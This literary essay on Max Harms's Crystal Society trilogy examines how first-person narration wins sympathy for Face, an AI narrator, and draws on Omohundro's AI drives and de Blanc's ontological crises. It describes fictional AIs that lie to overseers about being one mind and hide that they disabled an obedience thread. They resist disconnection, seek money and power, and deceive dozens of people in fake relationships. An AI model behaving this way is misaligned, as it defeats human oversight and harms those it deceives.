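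Booth also noticed that Austen mostly keeps readers out of Jane Fairfax's mind, because if they spent much time there, they would start to see Emma as Jane sees her. Jane is more accomplished than Emma and behaves better, and Emma's gossip makes her miserable.

*Crystal Society* keeps readers out of the mind of Mira Gallo, the laboratory's head of ethics, much as *Emma* keeps them out of Jane Fairfax's. Gallo correctly warns that the robot might kill a child. From her viewpoint, these chapters would be about a woman who sees a disaster coming and can't get her colleagues to act. But Harms reports only what she says and does, so the reader worries about how Face will get around her. Readers also know the people Face later courts with false dating profiles mainly as Face does, through a screen.

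### A captive who has to learn everything

Face is already a prisoner when the story starts, though she has done nothing wrong. In her siblings' memories, humans prod the robot to test its limits, and create minds and promptly kill them. She has no privacy either, because she hasn't yet learned to hide her thoughts and her siblings watch each one. When she starts to worry about destruction, they give her a collection of memories that illustrate death.

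The prologue prepares readers for this. In it, Face tells her listeners that they are in a prison whose keeper hides the truth from them. A few pages later, Face has keepers of her own. Readers who have accepted the role of "you" have already imagined being captives, so they naturally take the robot's side against the people who run the laboratory.

On Goodreads, David Thomas described most of the book as an AI "trying to escape one form of captivity or another". He found himself rooting for it and "feeling bummed by every setback", even though he thought some of its actions cold and calculating. It probably helps that escape is a modest aim, since readers can want Face to get free without having decided what she should be allowed to do afterwards.

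Face is also helpless for a while, like a baby. She can do complex mathematics, but when she first connects to the robot's senses she is almost blind. She sees a desk only as patches of light and dark, some lines and a wash of colour. She asks her readers to remember looking at Chinese or Arabic writing before they could read it, when they saw only strokes. Vista tells her that the confusion will pass, and that Vista will guide her until she can crudely make out humans, in five to eight minutes.

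Harms also uses these minutes to teach the reader. When Vista picks out the first human for Face, a shape glowing in infrared, Face stops to explain infrared to anyone unfamiliar with it. Srdjan, writing years after reading the trilogy, remembered Face's story as "an arc from a child, albeit a bright one, to a god", and missed that kind of growth in the hero of *Red Heart*. Senzanom objected on Goodreads that a narrator who knows nothing about the world lets an author explain everything, and thought much of the first hundred pages was telling instead of showing.

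Face also presents obstacles to the reader as problems to solve. A reader working out how a robot might get past a firewall stops asking, for the moment, whether it should. This depends on the reader enjoying the problem. Chris, another Goodreads reviewer, complained of "scores of pages" about web protocols, thought they contained technical inconsistencies, and wanted an editor to cut the book by more than half.

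In *Crystal Mentality* Harms uses the device to win sympathy for Face during a nastier scheme. By then Vision and Growth are much stronger than Face, while Wiki still thinks of the siblings as allies. In a passage that Goodreads lists among Harms's quotations, Face considers how to exploit him: "His naïveté could serve as a weapon against my stronger siblings." She immediately adds, "I had to try. I had to try something", then describes how badly the others outclass her. A reader who has shared her problems for a book and a half is likely to feel her desperation before noticing that she is planning to use a brother who trusts her.

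The third book makes the reader Face's accomplice in its first lines. Face announces that she was dead and no longer is, and Harms then shows the invented error messages on the page. The reader sees the same screen as the technicians in the Indian station but, unlike them, knows that Face is alive.

### "I", "we" and Body

Harms uses a few rules to keep the story readable, since its narrator is one of several minds in a single robot. "I" means Face alone, and "we" means the society or some group within it. The robot is called "Body", capitalized like a name.

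Dream lays down these rules when he first communicates with Face, telling her that he is Dream, she is Face, and they are two minds in one Body. He communicates silently by storing the experience in the shared memory and calling on her to imagine it, so Harms writes that Dream "thought" the message, and that Vista "showed" Face hers. A hundred voices name the two of them in a dozen languages, mixed with colours, textures and temperatures. Face says that humans have called this telepathy, but she dislikes the term because it is vague and suggests magic. To her it is more like sharing pieces of a mind than sending a message between minds. In a Catalan review on Goodreads, Nesllogi was impressed by how Harms presents such odd rules for narrating from inside a shared character.

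Face occasionally uses "my" for something the robot did. Looking back on some remarks it made aloud, she calls them "my comments about Myrodyn", apparently because she supplied the words, though all the minds in the robot shared its mouth.

Because the narration keeps "I" and "Body" apart, Face escapes much of the blame for what the robot does. When it lies or threatens someone, the idea may have been Growth's or Safety's, so a reader who likes Face can blame one of them instead. Her siblings also make her look warm by comparison. Wiki is interested in people only as a source of facts, and next to him a narrator who longs for company seems almost human. Hadas Sloin, a neuroscientist, loved the gap between what Body does and what goes on inside it, and suggested that everyone could have such a gap, though an AI more so.

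In the later Face chapters of the third book, the narrating "I" also includes Zephyr, who has more reason to complain about Face than nearly anyone else in the trilogy.

### Humans as an outsider sees them

In "Art as Device" (1917), the Russian critic Viktor Shklovsky introduced defamiliarization, which means making an ordinary thing look strange by describing it as an outsider would. He thought habit leads people to recognise a chair or a custom without really looking at it, and that art slows them down so that they see it again.

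One of Shklovsky's examples was Leo Tolstoy's story "Kholstomer", in which an old horse tells much of his own life. The horse can't make sense of the word "mine". People call him "my horse", which he finds as odd as "my air" or "my water". He sees men call a house theirs and never live in it, and concludes that humans care more about being able to say "mine" about a thing than about doing anything with it. The horse describes property without any of the usual justifications, which makes it look absurd. Shklovsky pointed out that Tolstoy keeps describing things this way to the end of the story, even after the horse has died and there is no outsider's view to explain it.

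Face also tries to explain laughter, in another of the passages that Goodreads lists. She finds nothing funny, and doesn't know the urge to "exhale and convulse in the very specific way that humans evolved to do". She thinks that laughter evolved among small groups of early humans to signal an absence of danger. Two friends laugh when a menacing stranger turns out to be harmless. If a large human picks on a small one and a bystander laughs, the bully learns that there is no need for concern. Jokes that depend on surprise puzzle her most. She suspects that sexual selection refined them, since a mate who can provide "regular benign surprises" is probably clever. Her theory also covers why people find it so hard to explain humour, since a joke is no longer a surprise once it is explained, and an explanation can't signal safety the way a laugh does.

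The passage is funny, partly because Face has just spent several paragraphs explaining jokes. It is also slightly sad, because she has never felt the relief of laughing and thinks she may never feel it.

But Tolstoy's horse suffers under the custom he describes, and his bewilderment counts against his owners, whereas Face studies laughter because she wants to use it. In the same passage she says that she may lack a sense of humour but can still use humour "as a tool". When the robot gives an earnest speech about how it would help any bakers it put out of work, Myrodyn smiles and then covers his mouth, and Face suspects that "he had not meant to display such a sign of joy". The description makes him seem like a shy animal in a wildlife film, but it also records something useful about what pleases him.

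*The storied lives of non-human narrators* (Bernaerts, Caracciolo, Herman and Vervaeck, 2014) argued that readers empathise with a non-human narrator that speaks about its experience, even as it keeps reminding them how unlike them it is. Face's remark about dancing has both effects. *Literary paths for posthuman exploration* (Smith, 2025) asked whether anthropomorphism, the habit of giving human traits to other things, can preserve the strangeness of non-human experience. It seems to in Face's case, because she borrows a human gesture to explain a reaction that isn't human, and says that she is borrowing it.

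In *Empathy for the inanimate* (2018), 200 participants judged stories whose characters were either living or inanimate, and who mostly either did things or had things happen to them. Participants felt less emotionally engaged by the stories about inanimate characters. They also found inanimate characters stranger than living ones, and the gap was wider when the characters acted than when things happened to them. A talkative robot is very different from an object in a short test story, but if the pattern carries over, Harms put things in the right order. At first, Face does hardly anything. Dream names her, the memories frighten her and the robot's senses overwhelm her. She starts to scheme only after readers have got used to her.

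Kaj Sotala wrote in his Goodreads review that the beginning of *Crystal Society* reminded him a lot of Greg Egan's *Diaspora* (1997). Egan also opens with the birth of an artificial mind, but he narrates it in the third person and in great technical detail, as software grows a citizen with no parents. For most of the chapter the new mind has no sense of self. It watches other citizens, learns to model them, and finally recognises itself as one more person in the scene. Egan explains much more than Harms about how such a mind might come into being, but his readers wait a long time for someone to care about, whereas Face says "I" in her first sentence.

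Breq, the narrator of Ann Leckie's *Ancillary Justice* (2013), is nearly the reverse of Face, who is one of many minds in a single body. Breq is the last fragment of an AI that once ran a warship and a large number of human bodies, so in the flashbacks "I" can guard a door and patrol a street at the same moment. Her motives are much easier to share than Face's, because she is grieving for an officer she loved and was forced to shoot, and she wants revenge on the ruler who gave the order. Leckie, too, keeps some victims at a distance, since readers never hear the story from the prisoners whose minds the empire destroyed so that it could use their bodies.

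### Chapters from other minds

Harms writes some chapters of *Crystal Mentality* in the third person, from Nathan Daniels's viewpoint rather than Face's. In one of them, Nathan doubts the robot but gets over it because "the captain was the captain". Zephyr showed him the evils of the American empire and led him to victory, so if she trusts the robot, he will too. Face takes no part in this moment, but because she has charmed Zephyr, she gains the trust of Zephyr's followers as well. Readers who watched the charming from Face's viewpoint now see how far its effects extend.

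The aliens make Face seem more familiar to readers by comparison. In the first book, the aliens send messages declaring that Earth is evil, with lines like "I am disgusted by fish". On the page for *Crystal Mentality*, the second book, Maja described a chapter told from a nameless viewpoint as perhaps the weirdest in the novel. Face, by contrast, uses words as humans do and wants to talk about people.

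Harms also tells part of the trilogy from a dog's viewpoint. Readers sympathise readily with a dog, which doesn't have to explain itself, argue or be clever. Face does a lot of all three, so the dog makes a useful comparison.

Zephyr's passages at the end of *Crystal Mentality* matter most, because here Harms gives an inside view of someone whom Face is deceiving. Readers follow Zephyr as she runs towards the bunker, and they know that she has believed a lie. Austen never gave readers such a view of Jane Fairfax. Readers who still sympathise with Face after these pages do so knowing what she does to the person who loves her. At least one reader still did. Cameron McAvoy, on the same page, admired the novel as a rare story that "encourages you root for the villain".

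### Whether "I" makes the difference

In 2012 the psychologists Geoff Kaufman and Lisa Libby reasoned that a first-person story creates an immediate sense of closeness to a character, while a third-person story is more likely to leave the reader a spectator. *Difficult Empathy*, a 2016 paper by van Lissa, Caracciolo and colleagues, tested this idea on a narrator almost as awkward as Face.

In one study, 76 Dutch secondary-school pupils, aged 14 to 18, read the first chapter of Knut Hamsun's *Hunger*. In it, a starving young writer wanders around Oslo, tells a stranger one lie after another for fun, and follows two women home. About 56% of the pupils read the chapter in the original first person. The others read a version that changed "I" to "Henrik" or "he" but kept all his thoughts. The pupils then rated how much they sympathised with him, how far they saw things from his perspective, and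 how much they trusted him.

The pronoun had no detectable effect on empathy, but readers trusted Henrik more in the third-person version. Van Lissa and colleagues suggest that readers treat an outside narrator as an authority. Such a narrator seems to vouch for Henrik by reporting his thoughts, whereas a man who tells his own story may have hidden motives.

This small experiment, with groups of about 43 and 33, would usually miss any difference much smaller than two thirds of a standard deviation, so first-person narration could still increase sympathy a little. The three questions about perspective-taking also didn't form a reliable scale, and about a fifth of the pupils didn't finish the chapter in time. The result is therefore mainly evidence against a large effect on sympathy.

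The *Hunger* experiment changed who was speaking but always gave readers the character's thoughts. *Reading Fictional Narratives to Improve Social and Moral Cognition* (2021) varied both. In its example, a mother called Sarah is upset with her daughter, and readers either learn what she is thinking or see her frown, hear what she says aloud, and have to infer the rest. In two experiments, with 258 and 262 participants, people read a short story in first person with the character's thoughts, in third person with the thoughts, or in third person without them. They then took tests such as reading emotions from pictures of eyes and interpreting the movements of animated shapes, and completed several measures of moral attitudes.

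Neither experiment found that the version mattered. But these tests measure whether a story makes people better at understanding others in general, which is a lot to expect from one short story. They don't show whether people liked the main character. A study by Salem and colleagues (2017), described in the same paper, is more relevant to that question. It compared a first-person version with several third-person ones and found that access to the character's mind affected how far readers took that character's perspective, whichever pronoun the text used.

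Other results are mixed. *Engagement with narrative characters* found that engagement depended on readers' own social abilities, not on words that mark a viewpoint. Some researchers have found that first-person stories absorb people more, but mainly people who already tend to fantasise and respond emotionally.

There isn't much support for the claim that first-person narration creates empathy by itself. If an editor changed "I would have been dancing" to "Face would have been dancing", readers would probably like her about as much. But most of her appeal would be gone if the line were "The robot turned its head towards the scientists", which describes only her outward behaviour. The first person may even make readers trust her less, as it seems to have done with Hamsun's narrator, and Face has plenty to hide.

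Face's habit of explaining herself might also make it harder for her to win sympathy. Van Lissa and colleagues describe an earlier finding by Maria Kotovych and others that readers identify more with a narrator who leaves more unsaid, perhaps because they fill the gaps from their own experience. Face leaves very little unsaid about what she wants, but readers who filled those gaps from their own experience would misunderstand her.

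### Readers who took to her, and readers who didn't

Reviewers' reactions offer some evidence about how the narration wins sympathy for Face. But reviewers are a small, self-selected sample, and people who hate a long novel about AI rarely finish it.

Sotala gave the first half of *Crystal Society* five stars out of five and the second half three. He compared the first half to *Inside Out*, the Pixar film about the emotions in a girl's head. He lost some of his interest when Harms turned from the politics inside the mind to the plans of the AI as a whole, as one would expect if the inside view was the main source of the book's appeal.

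Several readers on Goodreads thought Harms had struck the right balance between making the siblings alien and making them human. Sloin found them foreign enough to be believable as AIs and familiar enough to identify with, and Savenkov said much the same. Others found them too human. Christopher Galias almost stopped reading a quarter of the way in because some of the book seemed too anthropomorphic. A reader called Max enjoyed the siblings' dealings with one another, but wondered if they were "a bit too relatable" to be realistic.

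In *Crystal Mentality*, Face becomes much less human. Sloin considered this a natural and logical development for an AI, but liked the book less because of it. Harms may not be able to satisfy both Sloin and Galias, since Sloin missed the human likeness that bothered Galias.

The human characters win less sympathy. Maja thought many of those in the first book were one-dimensional, and added that Harms is right to write from an AI's viewpoint because he is better at it. A reviewer of the second book wanted livelier human characters and didn't find Zephyr particularly interesting, even though some passages are told from her viewpoint. Showing a character's thoughts evidently doesn't win sympathy unless readers find the character interesting.

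Flat human characters weaken a novel, but here they help readers sympathize with Face. Her schemes would be much harder to enjoy if the people around her were as vivid as she is. Some readers seem to have adopted her view of humans. Bria was glad that *Crystal Mentality* doesn't glorify human folly, and described people's foolish and emotional behaviour as "just part of the landscape" to be dealt with in pursuit of "The Purpose". William, who read the book in 2018, complained that Zephyr "does my head in". She bothered him less when he reread it in 2021, because he now appreciated that Face's interests had moved away from Zephyr.

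## Keeping the motives alien

Face's interests could move away from Zephyr because Zephyr was never the thing she wanted. To Face, Zephyr was a very useful ally and one admirer among billions of possible ones. One way to tell whether something is a means or an end is to imagine its purpose already achieved and ask whether you would still want it. A commuter who is already at the office has no reason to catch the train, but a person who rides steam trains for fun still does.

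Face applies this test to her own survival in the first chapter, when her siblings show her what death is. She would be satisfied with being dead if she could still know people and be known, but that is a contradiction, because there would be no "I" to do the knowing.

### Esteem and welfare

Face also values human welfare only as a means to human esteem, but for long stretches the two goals lead to the same behaviour. In the first book, Face edits the memoir of Linda Meyer, who ran a refuge for orphans in wartime Ethiopia and got them evacuated to Sweden. Face works through the night and loves the job, because even a manuscript gives her a look inside a human mind. Her edits improve the book and earn Meyer's gratitude. An AI like Face could also have good reasons to feed people and cure diseases, because starving people have little attention to spare for a celebrity, and people it has treated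 well will tell their friends.

But she has no reason to cure them anonymously. Seeking people's esteem also differs from seeking their welfare when someone needs to hear an unwelcome truth, when a person would be happier without her, and when she can do harm and let someone else take the blame. The two differ in emergencies too, since people may love the rescuer who pulls them out of a flood much more than the engineer who quietly mended the dam.

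Harms makes the contrast explicit with Heart, the late-arriving sibling. Myrodyn designs her to want human satisfaction as an end in itself. Vista says that if love means making another's goals a main part of your own, then Heart's love for humans defines her. Wiki suggests to Face that Heart may be her twin, but Face disagrees. She says that when Heart sees a human in a forest, Heart wonders why the human wants to be there, whereas Face wonders how to get the human's attention. Face thinks Heart would be content to be invisible if that helped people. Wiki replies that the two still look very similar to him.

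Most of the humans in the novel are in roughly the same position as Wiki. Heart writes the speech about the bakers that makes Myrodyn smile, but Face could have written one just as moving, and Myrodyn would have heard it in the same robot voice.

Later, Heart fills the shared mind with images of what she has found on the web, including hungry children, mass graves and people crying themselves to sleep. Face finds them interesting and indirectly important, but notes that they bear only tangentially on her Purpose. It is probably the coldest moment in the early chapters, though Face isn't being cruel. Her Purpose gives her no direct reason to care about the suffering.

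### Forty-three partners

Dating sites are Face's favourite places online. She creates hundreds of profiles, at first as experiments to measure how the messages she receives change when a profile mentions sex or shows a more attractive photograph. She stays in touch with some of the people who write back. One is Mwamba Kabwe, a systems operator in Tanzania. The siblings had promised him a fee for building them an email service, agreed among themselves not to pay it, and flooded the service with spam so that he would shut it down. Face courts him while posing as an 18-year-old from Zaire, first by email and then in late-night messages. Soon he and forty-two other people think of her as their girlfriend or, less often, their boyfriend.

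Text alone isn't enough for these relationships, so Face tries out a speech synthesiser on one girlfriend. After twenty-eight minutes, the girlfriend says that Face's voice sounds strange and asks her to repeat a word that sounded robotic. She breaks up with Face the next day. Dream then suggests hiring acting students to play Face's personas on phone and video calls, reading out lines that Face sends them. Most of the students quit when they realise that the person on the other end believes the relationship is real. About 7% warn that person, and Face sacks them immediately. Around 12% are happy to carry on, and many of them enjoy the intrigue. Face also begins relationships with eight of the actors, posing as a recluse who can't bear the telephone. One actress secretly contacts the woman she was supposed to deceive and persuades her to enter a three-way relationship with Face.

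Face concludes that lonely people really need someone they can trust to be real and to listen to their life stories, and that she is that someone. She does listen, more patiently than any human could across forty-three relationships.

A kind person who found themselves in Face's position, perhaps through a prank that went too far, would end the pretence as gently as they could, even if all forty-three hated them for it, and might introduce some of the lonely people to each other. An ordinary manipulator, such as a romance fraudster, would mention a sick mother or the price of a plane ticket, and vanish when the money arrived. Face does neither. She spends money on the pretence, editing manuscripts to pay for the actors, and she keeps writing back, which to Mwamba must look a lot like devotion.

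Face sacks the actors who tell the truth, which shows that she isn't kind, but a fraudster would sack them too. To distinguish Face from both a kind person and a fraudster, suppose that Mwamba has no money, skills or anything else anyone could use. He has met a woman in his own town and would be happier if he forgot about the girl from Zaire. A kind person would gladly let him go, and a fraudster would let him go without noticing. Face would try to keep him, and might give him excellent advice about his new girlfriend if that kept him writing to Face.

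With Avram Malka, the mercenary, she comes much closer to the fraudster. She poses as a young woman named Anna and tries to make him fond of her. The escape plan requires him to betray the Red Eagles, and he is less likely to hesitate if he cares about Anna. She values his affection for itself, as she does anyone's, but this time she mainly wants it for what it will make him do, and Malka couldn't tell the difference from a transcript of their calls.

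### Why every sibling needs money

The siblings need money for forty-three partners and for nearly everything else they want. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro explained why an AI might seek money whatever its goal. His first example is a robot built only to play chess, which prefers whatever leads to more and better chess. It has a reason to stay switched on, as the siblings do, and to stop anyone from rewriting its goal. It also has a reason to acquire computing power and money, because they would improve its chess, even though nobody gave it a wish to live or to be rich. Omohundro argued that such drives will appear in almost any capable goal-seeking system unless its designers counteract them.

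Harms summarized the idea for 80,000 Hours by saying that whether you want to grow coffee beans, be famous or end factory farming, you probably want money. He thinks the idea has turned out to be straightforwardly true.

Counting the possible outcomes shows why exceptions are rare. Suppose a machine can let its makers switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among five others. If each of the six is equally likely to be its favourite, the chance that it will want to stay on is five in six. If staying on offers ninety-nine outcomes instead of five, the chance is ninety-nine in a hundred. Engineers don't choose goals at random, so this calculation can't predict what any particular machine will do, but it shows why the makers can't rely on luck.

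The siblings behave much as Omohundro would expect. They earn money from editing, programming and educational films. Growth rents whole servers in five countries and parts of servers in eight more, and writes software that moves their files if a server goes down. Growth had begun learning to program weeks before anyone knew they would have a computer to practise on, because the skill was sure to be useful. Safety borrows from the others and goes into manufacturing. Face eventually discovers that Safety is trying to design robot-run bunkers, with factories and solar panels, that could carry on without any people. She tells him this is stupid, since trading with humans is so profitable.

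Heart is the best illustration because she is clearly unselfish. After she shows the others her pictures of suffering, Dream tells her, half joking, that she should conquer the world. Heart solemnly agrees, saying she needs power to save humans from themselves. She has already used the unlimited strength Myrodyn secretly gave her to seize the robot from her siblings, and she puts Safety to sleep for objecting to an escape. Knowing that a mind wants power therefore tells us very little about why it wants it. Growth wants power for its own sake, Heart wants to end hunger, and Face wants fame that will last for centuries rather than end early. At one point Face stops taking on new partners so she can spend the spare effort on finding mercenaries.

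Face also protects her goal, as the chess robot does. While she waits for replies from the mercenaries, she pities humans for their tiredness and their weak wills. The scientists have better associative memory and reasoning than she does, but she doubts that she would accept those abilities if it meant losing her tireless drive towards the Purpose.

Omohundro's argument is weaker for modest goals. A robot that wanted ten people to like it could stop at ten, or at most work to keep those ten. Harms gave most of the siblings goals with no such limit. Face's goal covers every human and Vista's covers the entire universe, and much of the plot follows from that scope. If Face had wanted only to be loved by the people in one laboratory in Rome, Mars would have mattered much less to her.

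### What counts as a human

Harms sees no reason to expect an AI to grow kinder as it gets cleverer. He suggested to 80,000 Hours that the many people who hope for this are generalising from their own childhoods, when they learned about distant strangers and came to care about them. Face learns an enormous amount about people, but none of it makes her want their welfare for its own sake. Learning can still change a goal in another way, by undermining the concepts used to define it.

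Suppose an explorer only wants to stand at the edge of the world. Halfway there, she learns that the world is round. She could give up, settle for the southern tip of South America, or decide that she had really wanted to go as far as possible, and so sail all the way around. She can't use her original goal to choose between these options, because it depended on the world having an edge.

Peter de Blanc called this kind of predicament an ontological crisis in "Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems" (2011). An agent's ontology, in his sense, is its model of the world: a set of possible states and the rules by which actions lead from one to another. Its goal gives each state a value. If the agent swaps this model for a better one with different states, the old values no longer attach to anything, and it can't plan until it has repaired them. De Blanc's suggestion, for simple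 models with finitely many states, was to translate. Each new state *n* is matched with a mixture of old states *o*, and the agent chooses the mixtures so that the two models agree as closely as possible about what will happen. If *T*(*o* | *n*) is the share of *o* in the mixture, the new state gets the value

*U*′(*n*) = Σ *T*(*o* | *n*) *U*(*o*).

In words, a new situation is worth the average of the old situations it most resembles.

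For Face, trouble starts when minds can be copied. In her first picture of the world there is one mind to a body, so she can count her admirers by counting heads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Zephyr adores her and she makes a thousand copies of Zephyr. In the old terms this might be a crowd of 1,001 admirers, or it might still be just Zephyr. If the crowd has a share *q* in the mixture, the total comes to

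1,001*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 1,000*q*.

Even if *q* is only 1%, the total is 11, the same as for Zephyr plus ten strangers whom Face has charmed one by one. Copying may be far easier than charming, so a small doubt about what counts as a person could lead Face to mass-produce copies instead of winning people over.

"Esteem" is just as hard to define. A human star would probably feel cheated if she had to rewire a fan's brain so that he couldn't help admiring her, but nothing in the Purpose, as Face first describes it, rules out her doing this to Mwamba. If she ran an adoring crowd inside her own mind, it is hard to say whether anyone would be adoring her or whether she would be daydreaming. The problem arises even on the dating sites, where Mwamba loves a teenager from Zaire who doesn't exist. Face wants to be known, yet she seems happy to count him as someone who esteems her.

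In *Crystal Mentality*, this crisis comes with an intelligence explosion, a rapid run of self-improvements in which each makes the next one easier. On the novel's Goodreads page, a reviewer named Tony thought the first-person account of the two together made the book outstanding. Another reviewer, writing in Spanish, particularly liked how a change in the AI's ontology alters what it takes its goals to mean.

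The change shows in how Face treats individuals. At the start of the second book she is a robot traveling uninvited to a colony, and she needs particular people to like her. By the end she is fighting for command of a swarm of robots, and she needs only one errand from Zephyr, which she secures with a pair of legs and a false story. She still wants human esteem, but she no longer has to talk to people much to win it.

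The third book gives some idea of whom the Purpose comes to count as human. Face copies the colonists' minds into her own, and the copy of Face that narrates the last chapter still counts Zephyr among the surviving humans. Face speaks the prologue to the first book after these events. In it, she tells the people in Athena's care that at least forty-six of them are humans whom Athena did not create. They were once her friends, and being separated from them is agony. Yet she addresses all her listeners as humanity and wants every one of them to know her. So a copy counts as human, and apparently so does a person made by another AI. Zephyr is the hardest case, because she becomes so mixed up with Face that a single "I" refers to both, and her love for Face is then to some extent Face's love for herself.

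### Strangeness from outside

The trilogy also has real aliens, the nameless, whom readers know only by their behaviour for most of the first book. The Goodreads blurb mentions that they have no mouths and no normal language. In one news item, they offer to open an embassy on Earth and ask for it to be on a new beach, built for them in the middle of the Atlantic. Face reports that they probably don't want to favour any country. The Chinese and the Japanese protest that the site should be nearer to where most humans live. Everyone treats the bizarre request as diplomacy because that is the most familiar human explanation.

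Readers see how the nameless behave and have to guess why, but they learn Face's motives before she acts on them. Her behaviour is horrible but makes sense given those motives, so by the time she hires the acting students, readers already understand what she is trying to do.

An alien seen from outside stays strange only as long as the author doesn't explain it. In Stanisław Lem's *Solaris* (1961), scientists study a living ocean for generations without finding out what it wants, and Lem keeps it strange by never showing its point of view. Harms gives the nameless a chapter from their own point of view in the second book, and readers disagree about the result. On the page for *Crystal Mentality*, Anna commended him for attempting something profoundly different from anything people know but found the aliens rather one-dimensional, while another reader thought them pretty well done. Eric Herboso,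 reviewing the first book on Goodreads, most enjoyed that "the aliens are alien". Hadas Sloin called the portrayal brilliant but wondered what the nameless had to do with the story.

Herboso also thought that Harms had avoided two common mistakes with the AI. He wrote that most science-fiction writers make their AIs too human, and a few make them incomprehensible, Lovecraftian horrors. The second mistake isn't really open to a writer whose AI narrates, because readers would give up on a narrator who explained nothing.

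### The price of a less human Face

Sloin found Face less compelling once she became less human, and hoped Zephyr would make up for it. For Sloin, Zephyr only partly did, because her repeated crises of faith in Crystal grew monotonous. But Sloin loved how dark the second book was and thought some chapters read like horror. Tony admired the ontological crisis and rated the second book "vastly better" than the first. Philonous missed the first book's charm and found the sequel a bit bloodthirsty. A reader who reviewed *Crystal Mentality* in November 2025 enjoyed finally seeing an overpowered robot do overpowered things, but wished Face had done more social scheming.

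That last complaint probably explains many of the others. In Rome, Face is weak, so she has to get what she wants through charm, patience and close attention to what people feel. Humans use these same methods on one another, and they make up most of what readers would call her personality. Her goal hardly changes once she has a base and a swarm, but she then has better tools and can often do without the ones that accounted for most of her likeability.

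The star ratings don't measure how many readers this put off. On Goodreads, the first book averages about 4.1 stars from 815 ratings, and the second about 4.2 from 300. Forty-seven people gave the first book one or two stars, and eight gave the second the same. People who disliked *Crystal Society* mostly didn't buy the sequel, so the sequel's average would probably have been higher even if Harms had changed nothing.

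### An ambitious person in a robot's body

Perhaps Face was never alien, and readers get on with her because they take her for an ambitious person. There is a good case for this, since she wants to be popular and fears being forgotten, like many people in history, some of whom cared as little as she does about anyone's welfare. A reader who decides on the first page that she is a narcissist will find plenty of support in the Roman chapters. Harms also chose the sibling who is easiest to mistake for a human being.

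The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) helps explain why Face is so easy to understand. Anscombe imagined a man who says he wants a saucer of mud. If he doesn't want it for anything, we can't make sense of him until he tells us what is good about having it. Vista, who would want to know how the mud looks from every angle, is much like this man. Face never has to explain what is good about being adored, because readers already know from their own lives. They may also read into Face a good deal that isn't there.

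Thomas Nagel gave a similar warning in "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974). He wrote that if he imagined hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects in his mouth, he would learn only what it would be like for him to behave as a bat does. In the same way, a reader who tries to imagine being Face may only be imagining a stronger version of their own vanity.

Readers can also make the opposite mistake and assume the AI is hostile. In June 2017, a reviewer on the page for *Crystal Mentality* admitted a weakness for "stories about computers that don't like us" and compared reading the book to being inside the mind of Skynet, the murderous network in the *Terminator* films. But Face likes humans more than anything else in the universe. Another reviewer gave a better warning in January 2025, writing, "This thing isn't Human. No matter how Human it seems."

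Nagel's point was about experience, but a motive is also a pattern of choices, which an outsider can learn. Chess players learn a program's style without imagining what it is like to be the program. Similarly, a reader can learn to predict Face without sharing the feeling that seems to explain her, and in this sense her motive can be understandable and still alien. Treating her as an ambitious human works well until a prediction depends on things that accompany ambition in people, such as shame, boredom, tiredness and a preference for praise from people they respect. Face has none of the first three and shows little sign of the fourth, so a reader who takes her for an ambitious woman will wrongly expect her to get tired of Mwamba.

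## Deception, and whether to believe the narrator

Readers learn to predict Face mostly from what she tells them about herself, but she is a practised liar. She lies to the scientists, to Zephyr, to her siblings and to forty-three people who think they are dating her, so she probably deceives the reader at times too.

You can deceive someone by lying, which means saying what you believe to be false so that they will believe it. You can also mislead them with true statements chosen to make them draw a false conclusion. And you can conceal something, by keeping a fact to yourself or leaving their mistake uncorrected.

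The first words the robot speaks aloud in Harms's trilogy include a lie. Naresh has been talking while Vista, who promised to listen, studied his trousers. The robot truthfully tells Naresh that it heard nothing of the last fourteen minutes, then claims that it was running internal diagnostics, which Face tells the reader is a lie.

That evening the siblings mislead an engineer called Marco, who greets the robot in Italian and is hurt that it doesn't know him, since he taught it football the week before. Wiki wants to explain that the siblings deleted the football program as useless and didn't bother to remember Marco's face because he isn't important. He thinks this would discourage Marco from wasting their time. Face blocks him and has the robot say that it sometimes struggles with faces. Marco offers to fetch a Dr Yan to work on its perception. This alarms Vista, who is its perception,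 so she has the robot answer that Dr Yan fixed the problem yesterday and that it is still adjusting. Face remarks that this is true in a sense. The fix was to kill the old Vista and install a new one. The answer is also safer than a lie, because Yan will probably confirm it if Marco asks.

The siblings also conceal things from each other. Nobody told the new Vista that there was an old one. She finds out only because Growth wants to regain some of the strength he spent asking Naresh an awkward question, so he announces that the humans killed Vista yesterday. The others had watched the old Vista beg and fight as the scientists took her, but did nothing because they knew a replacement would come.

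Vista checks this by following Growth's message back to the memory behind it, and sees that he is right. The siblings in these chapters hide things from each other more than they lie, probably because a false claim in the shared memory is easy to check and a private thought leaves nothing to trace. On her first day, Face notices that her thoughts are still going into the common memory. She reflects that hiding them will take practice, and manages to keep that thought private.

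### Passing for one mind

The scientists can't trace anything back to a memory, so lying to them is much easier. The siblings' biggest lie to them is that the robot has a single mind.

At first, the siblings who share the robot don't hide that there are several of them. The robot says "we", which Naresh takes for a quirk of grammar. When it explains that "I" and "we" mean different things, he realises that the robot's goal threads have never fused, and mutters that the failure is deeply pathological. Gallo then arrives with three muscular students and wants to disconnect the robot. Some of the siblings argue that saying "I" would be a lie, and would make it harder for humans to understand and help them. The others use their strength to overrule them, arguing that long-term social costs don't matter if everyone is about to die. From then on, the robot speaks as one mind with many purposes.

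Naresh assures Gallo that the obedience thread his team installed is working perfectly and suppresses any wish to survive. The siblings have already killed that thread, but they don't correct him. Yunna's makers in *Red Heart* want an AI that would tell him he was wrong.

The scientists see a robot sitting perfectly still and asking them, in a flat voice, to wait. It says it may be able to solve the problem by modifying a network structure that the siblings have made up. They avoid the word "I" until the imaginary repair is over, so that the new pronoun will look like a result of it. The robot then reports that it feels much better and thanks Naresh for pointing out the error. Gallo remarks on how convenient this is and asks how the robot did it. The siblings have it say, roughly, "Well, let me think", because humans say that and the siblings need time to write an answer. When the robot produces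 a metaphor about metaphors, Naresh is so pleased that he asks Gallo if she heard it.

Gallo makes the good argument that a system that doesn't care about its own survival doesn't ask about death. Dream replies through the robot that self-preservation is a goal, that the team removed the thread for it on Monday, and that the question was mere curiosity. The claim about the thread is a lie, since Safety is still alive. But the reply would have been misleading even if Safety had been dead. Monday's tests looked for a sibling who valued survival as an end in itself, and the other siblings want to survive as a means to other things. Gallo is worried about a machine that will act to stay alive for any reason, and Dream addresses only one of those reasons.

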